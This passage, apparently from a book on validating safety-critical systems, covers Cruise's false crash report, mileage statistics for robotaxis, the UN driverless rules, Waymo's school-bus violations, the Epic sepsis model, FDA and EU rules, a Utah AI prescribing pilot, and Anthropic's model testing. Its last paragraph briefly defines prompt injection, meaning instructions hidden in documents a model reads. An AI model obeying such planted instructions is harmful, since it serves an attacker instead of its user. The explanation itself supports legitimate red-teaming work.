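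Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and a fixation on correcting news stories that left out the Nissan. It did not find that Cruise had deliberately misled regulators, and noted that NHTSA received the full video within hours. However, its clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that Cruise mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA. Cruise's earlier reports had left it out. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in a federal criminal case that it had filed a false report, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

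California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Concealing the worst part of the crash probably hurt the company more than disclosing it would have, and it gave officials reason to doubt anything else a developer told them about its cars.

### How many miles would be enough

Before October 2023, Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. Under the 3/p rule for failure-free testing, this record supports 95% confidence only that the rate was below one such injury per 1.7 million miles.

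In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no more deadly than human drivers. They used the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. The 3/p rule, where p is the death rate per mile, gives 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

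A fleet that drives that far will probably have some fatal crashes, so testers will have to estimate the fatality rate instead. If they observe n deaths, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√n of the estimate. For a 20% margin, they would have to observe 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' fatality rate. Halving the margin to 10% would quadruple the distance to about 35 billion miles.

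The problem is less severe for more common events, such as injuries. Kalra and Paddock calculated that about 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. A company can therefore get useful evidence on injuries years before it gets any on deaths.

### Making rare events common in simulation

Simulated cars can drive billions of miles, but almost all of those miles are uneventful. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues made dangerous behaviour by the surrounding traffic much more common, then corrected the result for how rare that behaviour really is.

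Suppose another driver cuts in sharply once in a million miles, and the tested car crashes in one of every ten such cut-ins. On ordinary simulated roads, a tester would need about a billion miles to see 100 crashes. If the simulator produces a sharp cut-in every mile, the tester needs 1,000 miles. The tester then gives each crash a weight of one in a million, because the simulator made cut-ins a million times more common than they are. The estimate is 100 / 1,000 / 1,000,000, or one crash in ten million miles, which is the true rate.

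Nobody knows in advance which of the many possible manoeuvres in real traffic to make more common, so Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the simulated vehicles to choose them. Ordinary training would have failed because the vehicles would learn almost nothing from long uneventful stretches. The researchers therefore kept only the critical moments in the training data. The method found crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulation. The team also tried it on test tracks, where a real car reacted to virtual traffic.

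Unlike the adaptive stress tests of ACAS X, which also searched for failures, this method estimates a failure rate. The estimate is only as accurate as the model of how people drive. If the model assumes that sharp cut-ins happen once in a million miles but they happen once in 100,000, the estimated rate of crashes from cut-ins will be ten times too low. Even deadly manoeuvres are left out of the estimate if the model doesn't include them.

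Many traffic simulators also give the driving software a correct list of the objects around the car. Such a simulator would not have revealed the Tempe failure, because the software there was reacting to its own changing classification of the pedestrian. Reproducing that would require realistic raw data from the laser scanner, radar and cameras, which is much harder to generate.

### What the UN adopted in June 2026

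Neither road miles nor simulation alone can show whether a driverless car is safe, so regulators now combine several kinds of evidence. The UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first international rules for fully driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

There are two versions because countries approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, as in Europe and Japan. A parallel "global technical regulation" is for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides how to put it into its own law. China is already basing a more detailed national regulation on the global one, according to *ADS* (2026), a page on the vehicle regulation tracking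 site GlobalAutoRegs.

In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but Regulation 185 was still not in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to governments on 30 July, and they have six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. It fails if more than a fifth of them object.

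The rules require a manufacturer to provide several things:

- **A safety management system** that covers the car from design to the end of its service. Auditors from inside and outside the company check it periodically.
- **A safety case** for the claim that the car poses no unreasonable risk in its operating domain.
- **Tests in simulation, on tracks and on public roads.** The manufacturer must show that its simulator is credible, and the authority can run tests of its own.
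- **Monitoring and reporting in service,** with a recorder in each car that stores safety data.

The rules contain hardly any numerical pass marks. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely on safety management, the safety case and reporting more than on strict tests, according to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. The requirements for driving are general. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley, quotes one of them: "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Another requires the car to try to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid, a rule that the design of Uber's car in Tempe would have broken.

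Regulators have good reasons to avoid a fixed test. Manufacturers would tune their software to pass it, and no list of test scenarios could include everything that happens on a road. But without pass marks, the decision depends heavily on the skill of the people who assess the safety case. Few road authorities have ever assessed a driverless car, and even the FAA, with capable engineers and decades of experience, accepted Boeing's assumptions about MCAS.

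Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes how assessors would judge whether the tests cover enough situations. They would consider the operating environment, the driving skills tested, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules, without relying on any one of these alone. If a car is in a collision during testing, the manufacturer must find the root cause. If the software contributed, the manufacturer must show before approval that it has dealt with the cause.

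### The careful human driver

The rules also require a driverless car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but this standard is open to interpretation. Under a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer would explain how it applies the standard, and no method would count as better than the others.

A crash in January 2026 illustrates the difficulty. A car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before impact and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The model estimates how a person would have reacted from the same speed, so it does not show whether a careful driver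 would have been going 17 miles an hour past parked cars outside a school while children were arriving.

The UN forum has also left some difficult matters for future work, including remote assistance, which was a central issue in the Cruise crash. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet at once, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The motoring federation FIA supports the rules but describes them as a beginning and says the true test will be experience on the road (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

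### One branch of a safety case

A safety case for a driverless taxi would have a top claim, that the car poses no unreasonable risk in its operating domain, and dozens of branches beneath it. One branch could cover the hazard that injured the pedestrian in San Francisco. Its main claim would be that after a collision, the car does not injure anyone further by moving. This depends on four smaller claims:

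| Claim | Evidence | What an assessor should ask |
|---|---|---|
| The car notices any contact that could involve a person | Track tests that hit dummies at various speeds, angles and heights | Do the tests include places where the car's own body blocks its sensors? |
| After such a contact, it stays still until a person approves | Code review and tests of an ordinary program that locks the brakes | Can any other function, such as pulling over, override the lock? |
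| Remote staff can tell whether someone is under the car | Timed trials with hidden dummies, by day and night | What happens if the connection fails? |
| Staying still is not more dangerous than moving | Traffic data and simulations of crashes into a stopped car | What if the car is on a railway crossing or in front of an ambulance? |

The second claim makes the first much easier to support. If the car stays still after every unexplained bump, its software doesn't need to identify whether it hit a person or a bin, or which side the impact came from. Cruise's software had to classify the collision correctly before it could respond safely. With a brake lock, the safety argument would depend mostly on a short program that engineers can trace and test in the usual way.

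Some of the evidence can be numerical. If the car detects the contact in 300 varied dummy tests without a miss, the 3/p rule supports a miss rate below 1%. If the cars hit a pedestrian once in five million miles and the other claims hold, a car would then drive off with someone underneath less than once in 500 million miles. Nobody could show that directly by driving, but a company can measure the two rates used to calculate it. The conclusion still depends on the dummy tests resembling real accidents. Tests that used only standing dummies in front of the bumper would leave out a person thrown into the car's path by another vehicle.

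This branch of the argument also has to remain open to revision after approval. Every contact between a car in service and a person tests the first claim again, and engineers should re-examine that claim if the car misses even one. The company therefore has to record what happened and report it honestly.

### Self-certification in the United States

American law does not require any such argument. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the government does not approve a car before it goes on sale. The standards cover parts such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not whether software can drive. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if it finds a safety defect, usually after something has gone wrong.

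Sidley confirmed in March 2026 that the United States still had no federal regulation specifically for automated driving. The country supported the UN rules, but Sidley thinks it "almost certainly" will not copy them into its own. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked for public comments on how the draft might conflict with American standards or affect innovation. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over driverless cars and replace many state rules with a federal framework.

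NHTSA has been studying how its existing rules apply to vehicles that may have no steering wheel, and its *Technical Translation Research* (2025) describes a review of 81 standards. The agency also requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. In 2026, it asked to renew this requirement for three years in a lighter form, which it says focuses on the information most critical for safety.

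For now, the states mostly decide who may test or operate driverless cars. California requires permits, which is why it could stop Cruise. In 2018, Arizona had no application process that examined the safety of Uber's tests, and the NTSB criticised the state for not creating one afterwards. The NTSB also urged NHTSA to require developers to submit safety assessments, which had been voluntary, and to evaluate them.

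### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has published much better evidence than Uber or Cruise ever had. Its figures to the end of September 2025 cover 127 million miles without a human driver. Over that distance its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and about 80% fewer crashes with any injury.

Waymo's researchers described the method in a 2025 paper in Traffic Injury Prevention. They count all crashes that involve a Waymo car, whoever was at fault, and divide by the miles driven. The human rate comes from police records in the same cities. The researchers leave out motorways, give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, and adjust the number of minor injury crashes upwards, since people don't report all of them to the police. Waymo publishes its data, so outsiders can repeat the analysis.

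The difference in injuries is too large for any of these adjustments to explain, but the comparison has limits. Waymo chose the method and employs the researchers. The human average includes drunk drivers, teenagers and old cars without automatic braking, so beating it is easier than matching a careful driver in a new car. The software also changed many times over the 127 million miles, so Waymo's average covers many versions.

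The figures show little about deaths. At the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 1.4 deaths over 127 million miles. An equally deadly fleet would therefore have about a one in four chance of driving that far without causing any.

### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a bus as children got off.

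The school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on its buses, had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year by late November. It said at least five happened after Waymo told it that a software update would solve the problem. Waymo installed another update across its fleet by 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December, but the district recorded more violations after that update too. In January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation.

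None of these incidents injured a child, so none appears in Waymo's injury statistics. A car can have an excellent crash record while repeatedly doing something that will eventually kill someone. The school bus rule is one of the easiest to write down in advance, and a company could test it with a real bus on a closed road. The hard part seems to have been getting the software to apply the rule to every arrangement of lanes, lights and stop arms.

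Waymo could update its whole fleet in days, an advantage over conventional carmakers, which have to call vehicles into garages. But without the cameras on Austin's buses, it might have taken much longer to discover that the fix had failed.

### Does waiting cost lives?

About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. Kalra and David Groves argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that waiting to release driverless cars until they are nearly perfect would lead to more deaths. They compared the number of deaths if the cars were released once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with the number if they were held back until they were 75% or 90% safer. They did this for 500 scenarios that varied how quickly the cars would spread and improve.

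In nearly all the scenarios Kalra and Groves compared, releasing driverless cars early saved more lives than waiting, in some cases hundreds of thousands more over several decades. This is partly because even slightly safer cars would prevent deaths during the wait. Suppose driverless cars took over a tenth of the country's driving, on which human drivers would cause about 4,000 deaths a year. Cars that were 10% safer would prevent 400 of those deaths each year, so waiting ten years would lead to 4,000 more deaths. Kalra and Groves also assumed that the cars would improve faster once they were widely used.

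The calculation assumes the cars are known to be 10% safer, but critics such as Philip Koopman object that nobody knows this when deciding whether to release them. By the arithmetic above, measuring a death rate to within 10% takes about 35 billion miles of driving. A company that releases its cars hoping they are slightly safer may find out years later that they are more dangerous. Koopman also objects to judging safety by the average alone. If driverless cars saved drunk drivers but killed more pedestrians, total deaths could fall while pedestrians who never chose to use the technology faced more danger.

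Bad crashes can also delay the technology. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months after the Tempe crash, and Cruise never recovered from the San Francisco crash. Kalra and Groves recognised that public reaction to early crashes might slow adoption, but this effect is hard to quantify.

Waymo's record makes the case against waiting stronger than it was in 2017, because the benefit is no longer only a forecast. If its cars prevent four out of five injury crashes, keeping them off the road for another year would lead to more injuries. That is a reason to let Waymo expand, but not to trust a new company whose software has no such record. Uber and Cruise could also have argued that their cars would save lives, but those cars lacked safeguards that would have taken weeks or months to add, not decades.

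Regulators can also delay one part of a service and leave the rest running. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools while children were getting on and off buses, until the company fixed the software. Waymo did not agree, although doing so would have removed the danger to those children and lost the company a few hours of business a day.

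## A hospital sepsis model and the rules for medical AI

Hundreds of hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, before outsiders published a large test of it. The hospitals had no check comparable to the bus cameras in Austin that exposed Waymo's trouble with school buses.

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection that damages the patient's organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't recognize sepsis while it is developing. Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released its sepsis model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a risk score from the data in a patient's record, and a hospital can set it to alert staff when the score reaches a threshold. The model is a logistic regression,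 one of the simplest kinds of machine learning, which adds up weighted facts about the patient.

### What an alert meant to a nurse

In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's own hospital. They counted an alert whenever a score reached 6. Scaled down to 1,000 hospital stays, their results were:

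| | Stays per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Patient developed sepsis | 66 |
| Model raised an alert | 181 |
| Alert, and the patient had sepsis | 22 |
| Alert, but no sepsis | 159 |
| Sepsis, but no alert | 44 |
| Alert, and sepsis that staff had not treated with antibiotics in time | 5 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Of the patients with alerts, 12% had sepsis, so a nurse would have to check about eight of them to find one case. Among all patients, 6.6% had sepsis. An alert therefore less than doubled the chance that a patient had sepsis, and the absence of one lowered it only to 5.4%.

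An alert helps most when doctors have not already acted. A nurse would have to answer about 38 alerts to find one patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. These figures count only one alert per patient, but a model that recalculates every 15 minutes can raise many more.

Nurses who learn that seven out of eight alerts are false will reasonably respond more slowly to all of them, which makes the true alerts less useful. In April 2020, the Michigan hospital paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, this was three to four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 patient arrived. Distribution shift may have made the model less accurate, since Epic had developed it before the disease existed. But the patients were also sicker, and even accurate alerts can overwhelm a ward that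 is short of staff.

### A good prediction of the wrong thing

Epic's information sheet put the model's area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of accuracy, at 76% to 83%. Singh's team found an AUC of 63%. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so tossing a coin would get 50%.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains the gap. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when.

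The first version used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspected an infection and ordered antibiotics at noon, the score could rise at 12:15. Some tests would count this as a success, although it would tell the doctor nothing new. In 2024, researchers tried the model using only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or medical tests, and it did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

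Epic, which had built the model on 405,000 patient encounters, disputed the 2021 findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It argued that hospitals should tune the model before using it. Tuning the alert threshold would have let Michigan choose between fewer false alerts and fewer missed cases, but it would not have raised the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

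Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong and said the disagreement was about the definition of sepsis. In safety engineering terms, the model passed verification against Epic's requirement, but the requirement failed validation, as happened with MCAS.

Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version with AUCs from 47%, which is worse than chance, to 83%. Hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses have the most to gain from a good warning, but the model did worse there, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

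### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and Epic lets each hospital train it further on the hospital's own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

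| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with an alert who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis patients the test left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and this time Epic's own figures, 83% to 86%, were close to what outsiders found. But relying on another hospital's test is risky. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases.

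The last row also matters because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 60% of the remaining 70% of sepsis patients is only about 42% of all sepsis patients. False alerts also remain common. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours.

The test may also slightly overstate the model's performance, because Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. They did not study whether the model saves lives. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

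The first two conditions for checking before deployment failed for the original model, because Epic had specified the wrong target and results from one hospital were poor evidence about the next. The third held because the formula stayed fixed, but it no longer holds across hospitals now that each trains its own version. A hospital without sepsis alerts can run a model for a few months with the scores hidden from staff, then compare them with what happened to the patients. Patients could die because of that delay if the model turned out to be very good, but a hospital would have lost little by delaying the original version.

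### Why no regulator had to approve it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which exempts software that only helps clinicians decide. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a patient's records.
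3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
4. The professional can review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

When Epic released its model, the FDA had not finished its guidance on what these criteria meant. The model computed a score from ordinary records and left the decision to staff, so it arguably met the first three. It was less clear whether it met the fourth, because a nurse who sees a score of 7 from a proprietary formula can't easily check the reasoning behind it. Hospitals could start using the model without anyone settling the question.

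In September 2022, the FDA said in nonbinding guidance that software for time-critical decisions, which would include sepsis alerts, was a medical device. By then hundreds of hospitals had the model, and the FDA did not make hospitals turn such models off.

The FDA replaced that guidance in January 2026, dropping the statement that exempt software must not support time-critical decisions. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* warns against reading this as a general exemption, because the FDA still classifies time-critical software as a device in several examples. The National Law Review suggests that the remaining language about time-critical software may be an oversight. The CITI Program, which provides compliance training, still lists sepsis alerts as devices.

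According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, software is probably exempt from regulation as a device if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options and explains its reasoning well enough for a clinician to judge. Software that reads images or signals, issues urgent directives or does not show its logic is probably a device. A company with a new sepsis alert should therefore expect to need FDA review.

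Law firms disagree about how much the FDA's position has changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift. Sheppard Mullin sees a significant one, and notes that the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software a day after issuing the revision. Covington is probably right about which software the FDA still regulates, but the withdrawal leaves companies with less direction on how to test that software.

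From 28 December 2026, a federal rule will no longer require certified record systems to disclose how a predictive tool was built or how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Hospitals will also lose this source of information on the exempt tools, though they can still ask the vendor or test the tools themselves.

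### What a device maker must show the FDA

Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. The product must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must raise no new kind of safety problem and leave it at least as safe and effective. For a program that flags suspicious scans, the main evidence is usually a test on stored images for which experts have agreed on the correct answers.

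A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, in which the FDA judges it on its own merits and may set special conditions. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, usually with clinical trials.

By most counts, about 97% of AI devices take the 510(k) route. It does not require a prospective test, in which researchers follow new patients as staff use the device. Performance can also decline over a series of devices, each judged equivalent to the one before. Suppose a program detects 95% of brain bleeds, and the FDA accepts a successor that detects 93% as equivalent. If each later product may also be two points worse than the last, the fifth successor could detect only 85%, although no single comparison looked alarming. A regulator can prevent this by also setting an absolute minimum, as it can when it approves the first device of a kind.

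### Approving updates in advance

A company normally needs a new clearance to change a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a pacemaker better than a model that its developers want to retrain every few months. Since December 2022, US law has let companies submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the planned changes without a new clearance.

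The plan has three parts. One describes the intended changes, another sets out how the company will develop and test them, and the third assesses their benefits and risks. Take an invented program that flags possible brain bleeds on CT scans. Its plan might include these terms:

- **Change:** the company may retrain the model once a year on images from new scanner models.
- **Test set:** 2,000 scans, 400 of them with bleeds, from hospitals that supplied no training data.
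- **Pass mark:** the company must be confident that the new version detects at least 87% of bleeds, using the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. False alarms must not increase.
- **If it fails:** the old version stays in use.

Suppose the retrained model finds 368 of the 400 bleeds, or 92%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 400), about 2.7 percentage points, so the lower end of the range is 89.3% and the update passes. A version that found 356 bleeds, or 89%, would fail because the lower end would be 85.9%. The company would need a new application to detect tumours as well, because that would be a different intended use.

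Even under a plan like this, the model could pass overall while doing badly on the new scanners that prompted the update. If only 40 of the bleeds came from those scanners and the model found 33 of them, its true detection rate on them could be anywhere from about 71% to 94%. The plan should therefore require enough scans from each type of scanner.

Another weakness is that the company could pass by luck after repeated attempts. A version whose true detection rate is exactly 87% has about a 2.5% chance of passing. If the company tried 20 such versions independently, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed. Limiting the number of attempts, or using new test scans each time, would deal with this.

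Aviation authorities forbid models to learn in service, and a change control plan can give similar protection without preventing updates for years. Each update is a new version that must pass a test the regulator saw in advance. The protection depends on the quality of that test. If Epic's model had had such a plan with a test based on billing codes, every update could have passed and still predicted the wrong thing.

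### Recalls and missing clinical tests

By July 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, according to TechTarget. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier list of 950 devices in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They checked which devices appeared in the FDA's recall database and whether the agency's public summaries reported a clinical test of each device, either on past data or in a prospective trial.

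Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all 510(k) devices. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved.

Devices without a reported clinical test had 2.8 times the odds of a recall as devices with one, after adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty. For example, if 4% of devices with a reported test were recalled, about 10% of those without one would be. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls.

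The link is plausible, since a clinical test could have caught many of these errors before sale. But the study can't show that missing tests caused the recalls. It did not adjust for how widely hospitals used each device, and users have more chances to find faults in a popular device. Some companies may also have run tests that the FDA's summaries left out. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. In an analysis of 903 devices, Ren and Caiani (2026) also found more recalls among those with missing information on clinical studies. The two studies probably cover many of the same products, so the second is only partly independent confirmation.

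A recall count also misses faults that nobody notices. The original sepsis model could not appear in it because it reached hospitals without FDA clearance. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective tests, or granting clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. An expiring clearance would let useful devices reach patients early while still requiring the company to measure how well they work.

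### What the EU will require

The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. High-risk systems include AI in products that already need an outside assessment, such as most diagnostic software, and AI for certain listed uses, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. A sepsis alert would almost certainly be high-risk, even if a clinician made every decision.

Before selling such a system, the provider must identify and reduce its risks. The provider must test the system against suitable measures and thresholds that it has chosen in advance. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as free of errors as possible, and must reflect the setting where people will use the system. A provider that trained its model on data from three health systems would have to explain why the results should hold at a rural hospital.

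The Act also requires the system to be accurate and robust throughout its life. Providers must state its accuracy in the instructions and make it resilient to errors and faults, with a backup if necessary. They must guard against people who tamper with the training data or feed the model adversarial examples. If the system keeps learning after sale, they must prevent its own outputs from corrupting what it learns. A sepsis model could have this problem if its alerts changed which patients doctors treated and it then retrained on the resulting records.

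The provider must keep technical documents and automatic logs, design the system so that people can oversee and stop it, and monitor it after sale. A substantial change requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment are exempt, much like those in an American change control plan.

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no numerical pass mark. It leaves the details to technical standards, and partly because those are late, the EU amended the Act in 2026 to postpone the high-risk requirements. The start date for the listed uses moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In the meantime, medical software in Europe must still meet the EU's device rules.

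### An AI that prescribes acne treatment in Utah

The sepsis model only advised clinicians, but in October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatments. Adults send photographs of their faces and answer questions, and the system chooses from a list of approved topical treatments. It does not prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

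Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) says it is not "an endorsement or approval" of the company's use of AI, although news headlines said that Utah had approved the pilot. The agreement suspends certain state rules for 12 months and bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm. But a state can't suspend federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

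The stages can be judged by the errors they are likely to reveal:

| True rate of harmful errors | Chance of at least one among 100 patients | Among 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

If 100 patients are treated without a harmful error, the 3/p rule gives 95% confidence only that the rate of harmful errors is below 3%. With 500 patients, the limit falls to 0.6%. The stages will expose a system that often picks the wrong treatment, but they will probably miss a rare, severe reaction or a mistake that affects one small group of patients. For instance, if 1 patient in 50 has very dark skin, the first stage will include about two of them, far too few to test whether the AI reads their photographs correctly.

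The table also assumes that the physician recognises every error. A reviewer who sees the same photographs and answers as the AI can't know that a patient forgot to mention a pregnancy, or that a rash will appear next week. Finding such harms requires contacting patients later. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the patients got better, and a physician who sees the AI's choice first may be inclined to accept it.

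The weekly sample is the weakest check. Suppose the system later issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, a physician reviews 20 of them, and an update introduces a harmful error in 1 prescription out of 100. The sample would include such an error in only 18% of weeks. Finding the first one would take more than five weeks on average, and by then about 55 patients would have received a harmful prescription. Returning to full review after every update would catch most errors this frequent sooner.

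These odds may be acceptable for mild acne, because most mistakes will cause irritation or leave the acne untreated, and some patients would otherwise get no care. They would not justify letting an AI prescribe blood thinners, where an error that harms 1 patient in 1,000 could be fatal.

Utah's draft law, published in November 2026, defines review more strictly. As Nonalgorithmic explains, a clinician must judge each output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Checking only a sample or checking afterwards does not count, so only the first stage of the acne pilot would qualify. Later stages could go ahead only under a temporary agreement with the state, like the one Nolla has. The draft also excludes review by clinicians who have too many outputs to judge each one properly, which would describe many nurses who received sepsis alerts.

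## Pre-release testing of general-purpose AI models

Nolla's acne system has one task and chooses from a short list of treatments, whereas a general-purpose model can write a wedding speech, repair a company's billing software or advise a nurse about a drug. Its developer doesn't know how each customer will use it. Developers test such models anyway and usually publish the results in a system card, a long document describing the model's abilities, the tests it underwent and its known faults.

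The American company Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, which is among the most capable models available to customers, on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to anyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply for access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version is dated 1 September, only ten weeks before this release. By comparison, Boeing's MAX 7 airliner took more than eight years to certify.

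### From capability tests to the release decision

Anthropic's safety policy lists abilities that would make a model much more dangerous, such as helping experts develop new biological weapons. If a model has one of these abilities, the company has to protect it more strictly. To test for the biological weapons ability, Anthropic gave scientists research tasks to complete with the model's help, including one about viruses that infect bacteria.

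Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed review of the system card. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier Claude model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the threshold. Mowshowitz agrees but wants to know what result would have reached it.

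The nearest counterpart in safety engineering is hazard analysis followed by a numerical requirement. SMIRK's developers wrote down that their network must recognise 93% of pedestrians, so anyone could check whether it did. Anthropic collected its figures and then judged whether they were high enough, so there was no stated threshold that its model could fail to meet.

In red teaming, people or programs test a model by acting as attackers or careless users. This is much like the searches for failures in ACAS X. Red teamers try to get dangerous help from the model despite its safeguards. They also hide instructions in web pages or documents that the model will read while working for someone else, an attack called prompt injection.

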